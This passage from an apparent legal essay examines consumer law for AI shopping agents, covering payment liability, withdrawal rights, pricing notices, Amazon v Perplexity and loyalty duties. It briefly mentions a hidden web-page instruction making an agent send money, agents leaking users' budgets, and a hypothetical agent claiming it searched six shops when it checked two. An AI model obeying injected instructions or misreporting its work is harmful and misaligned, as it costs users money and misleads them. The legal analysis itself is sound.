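Other cases fall under the ordinary law of mistake, which usually releases one party only if the other had reason to know of the error. When programs make the contract for both sides, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. Most of the judges decided that the programmer's knowledge counted, found that the programmer on the winning side hadn't known of any mistake, and held that the exchange had broken its contract. A shopper would struggle under that test, since a merchant's programmer will rarely know that somebody's agent has misread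 an instruction.

### Who bears the loss?

If the contract stands, the shopper may still hope to get her money back from her bank. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers, and it limits her loss from unauthorized payments. If her card is stolen and she reports it within two business days of finding out, she loses at most $50. But if she gave somebody her card or login, she bears the loss from that person's payments until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the regulation's official commentary, this applies even when a relative or colleague spends more than she allowed.

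Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so a court would probably attribute an agent's payment either to the consumer or to the company behind the agent. Neither helps her much, because she either authorised the payment herself or gave the company access to make it. She has a better case if a criminal steals her card number from the agent, because the regulation covers access obtained by fraud. It is less clear who pays when a hidden instruction on a web page makes her agent send the money.

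American credit card rules also cap customers' losses from unauthorised use at $50 and let customers dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The runner could dispute the charge if the merchant had packed the wrong box, but not if her agent had chosen the walking shoe, because the merchant would have delivered what the agent ordered.

In the UK and the EU, a payment generally counts as authorised if the customer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank, so a badly chosen pair of shoes leaves her in much the same position. British credit card companies share the seller's liability for broken contracts on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, but here the seller hasn't broken the contract. EU banks usually have to authenticate an online payment with a code tied to its amount and payee. Despite exceptions, such as some small payments, this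 rule makes it harder for an agent to spend much while the customer is away.

Buyers may have less protection in agent-only stores that take stablecoins. In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying Regulation E to consumer accounts that hold stablecoins, but it withdrew the proposal in May.

When an agent doesn't work as it should, the shopper may do better to claim against the company that supplies it than against the shop or the bank. In its *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, separates the shopper's contract with that company from her contract with the shop. EU rules on digital services could give her a claim under the first contract. The shop, which did nothing wrong, could keep its sale.

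The European Law Institute later published model rules that would sometimes put the loss on the shop. Article 22 limits how far a purchase counts as the consumer's own if her agent departs from what people could reasonably expect, according to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this was fair to traders. The rule also gets harder to apply as people learn how agents fail. If everyone knows that an agent misreads one order in fifty, a shop could argue that the shopper should have expected the mistake.

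### Notices that only an agent receives

New York began enforcing its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act in November 2025. A shop that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set her price must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The notice must appear near the price, in the same medium, and an average consumer must be able to see and understand it easily. A violation can cost the shop up to $1,000.

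Suppose the shop sends an agent the price in one data field and the notice in another. The notice would be in the same medium as the price, but the average consumer would not see it. The Act doesn't mention shopping agents, so it is unclear whether the shop would have complied. The Act also doesn't require the agent's provider to pass the notice on.

The Act may also apply to haggling. Its definition of personal data includes anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. In the simulated sales of cars and homes, many buyer agents revealed their users' budgets, and sellers priced accordingly. A real seller agent that used a New Yorker's budget to set her price might have to give the notice. She would learn from it that her data had affected the price, but not which data or what anyone else had paid.

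Sellers in the EU also have to tell consumers before a sale if automated decision-making has personalised the price, along with other facts such as the total price and the main features of the goods. The European Law Institute argues that these duties should stay the same when an agent shops, and that sellers should also have to provide contract terms in a form that software can read. But it would treat terms available to the agent as available to the shopper. The seller would then have done its duty by informing the agent, and the shopper would depend on the agent to pass the information on.

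She could even lose a protection because her agent negotiated for her. EU courts can strike out unfair terms from a seller's standard conditions, but the directive on unfair terms doesn't cover individually negotiated terms. If her agent accepts a shorter period for reporting faults in return for €5 off a dehumidifier, the seller could argue that the parties negotiated that term, even though she never knew about it. The institute suggests letting courts review such terms for fairness anyway.

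The EU's right of withdrawal may help her more than any of these notices. A consumer who buys goods online can normally cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The runner could send back the walking shoes without proving whether she, the agent or the shop had made the mistake, though she might have to pay the postage. The UK has a similar right. The United States has no general federal right to return online purchases, so an American runner would depend on the shop's policy.

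The right of withdrawal has exceptions that matter for agents. It doesn't cover custom-made goods or hotel rooms for particular dates. A buyer also loses it for digital content once the supply has begun, if she agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that she would lose the right. Her agent might tick both boxes while completing the purchase. The flour-mill analyst wouldn't count as a consumer, because she was buying for work.

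Even where the right of withdrawal applies, the shopper has to notice the problem within 14 days. If she finds the same dehumidifier for €20 less on the third day, she can return hers and buy the cheaper one, but she has no reason to do so if she never sees the cheaper offer.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

None of this helps if a shop can turn the agent away. Amazon's case against Perplexity, an American AI company, has tested whether federal computer-hacking law lets a shop do that. Perplexity's Comet browser contains an Assistant that can shop in a user's own Amazon account. According to the appeals court, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site.

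Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't welcome in the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that Perplexity declined to let Amazon identify and block the Assistant by its user-agent string, the line of text with which software names itself to a website. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity disguised the Assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

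The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly entering private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that users should be free to choose their own AI, and that Amazon objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

On 9 March 2026, a district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The judge thought Perplexity's access probably needed Amazon's permission, whatever Amazon's customers had allowed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon defended the injunction on appeal, calling Perplexity's Comet "a textbook violation" (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026). The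 Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief against Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on the question and vacated the injunction, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges reasoned that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's tool, so Perplexity itself probably hadn't broken the law. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To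 Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling covered only the injunction, so Amazon could still argue the rest of its case in the lower court.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), a trade report, says the ruling leaves retailers with agent traffic that no statute lets them bar, which goes further than the court did. According to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*, the judges confined the ruling to the facts before them and set no broader principles for AI agents. The court also didn't order Amazon to admit agents, and ten days after the September decision, news broke that Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse.

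The ruling depended on who was accessing the site, so it doesn't settle whether an agent must identify itself. There are good reasons to require identification. A shop needs to tell customers' agents from criminals' bots, and a buyer disputing an order would benefit from a record of which agent placed it. Perplexity's worry is also reasonable, since a shop that can recognise an agent can block it, and may do so to protect its advertising income.

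The European Law Institute would require agents to identify themselves, including those that work for shops. It would also forbid shops to ban customers' agents without a good reason or treat people worse for using one. Amazon would get the identification it wants, and Perplexity's users would get access. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a good reason. Preventing fraud surely would, but protecting advertising income shouldn't, or almost any large shop could ban agents.

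### What regulators have said

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published research and guidance on AI agents on 9 March 2026. According to the guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and ordered to compensate customers.

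The guidance gives the example of an agent that finds deals for people. The business behind it should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A summary that claims "cheapest of six shops" when the agent asked only two would fall well short of that standard. The guidance therefore covers the rejected and missing offers that AP2's signed records leave out.

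The CMA is less definite about honest mistakes. In its research, it lists possible safeguards such as audit logs, mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and clear liability when agents go beyond a customer's instructions, but it doesn't say who is liable now. It also warns against "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" of a market that is still changing quickly.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law, with digital contracts and personalisation among the topics under debate. In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (February 2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE expected the proposal in the last quarter of 2026. At the European Law Institute's webinar, the Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer praised the model rules for adding legal certainty but warned that some might go too far and hold back innovation. The institute is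 now drafting standard contract terms for shopping agents with UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law. The project is due to end in March 2027, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can use its general powers against deception. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" and, according to the commission, had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises that its agent finds the best price should have evidence that it does.

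### Should a shopping agent be loyal?

A human agent normally owes a duty of loyalty to the person she acts for. An estate agent acting for a seller, for example, can't secretly take money from the buyer. UETA creates no such duty for a shopping agent because it treats the software as a tool. The company that provides the software has only the duties set by its terms and by consumer law, which allow it to earn money from sellers as long as it doesn't mislead anyone.

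The American law professor Jack Balkin has argued for years that companies entrusted with people's data should owe them duties like a doctor's or a lawyer's. The case seems stronger for a company whose software also spends people's money. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied to Balkin in 2019 that a company can't easily be loyal to its users when its profits depend on advertising and its directors answer to shareholders. The same conflict would arise for a free shopping agent funded by commissions. A strict duty might force its provider to charge a monthly fee, which would put off some of the people who most need the help.

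Courts may also be reluctant to find such a duty in existing law. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for customers, and took commission from the lenders, didn't owe those customers a duty of loyalty. The dealers were pursuing their own interests in selling cars. A platform that provides shoppers with an agent to use in its own store could make a similar argument.

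The European Law Institute considered requiring an agent to work only for the consumer. It concluded that full and clear disclosure of possible conflicts of interest was more workable, partly because a strict rule could affect assistants on shopping platforms and in smart appliances. Its model rules also require suppliers to let consumers confirm purchases, object to them or switch the agent off, and to warn consumers about traders that the suppliers know to be a problem.

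Disclosure is cheaper, but it leaves most of the checking to the shopper. She may read "we may earn commission from some partners" when she signs up and never think of it again. A notice beside a particular purchase, such as "this shop paid us $9, and the same model cost $20 less elsewhere", would be better, but few companies would write that unless they had to.

A duty of loyalty would also make a shopper's claim easier to prove. In English law, and generally in American law, a person whose agent takes a secret commission can claim the commission without proving that she paid too much. A shopper who uses software could seldom prove she overpaid, but under this rule she would only have to show that the seller had paid the agent's provider and that nobody had told her.

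The duty wouldn't cover mistakes, such as taking the first acceptable offer or favouring the top row of a page, which an agent can make even when no commission is involved. For those she would need a duty of care that requires the company to test its agent for known biases and correct what it finds. No agent is likely to pass every test, but the law expects only reasonable skill from estate agents and could treat shopping agents the same way. Repeated-run audits could help courts decide what reasonable skill means for software.

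A limited version of the loyalty duty would be a reasonable start. Companies could still earn commission, and so could still offer free agents. But they would have to show the amount with each purchase, and they would owe the shopper any payment they hid.
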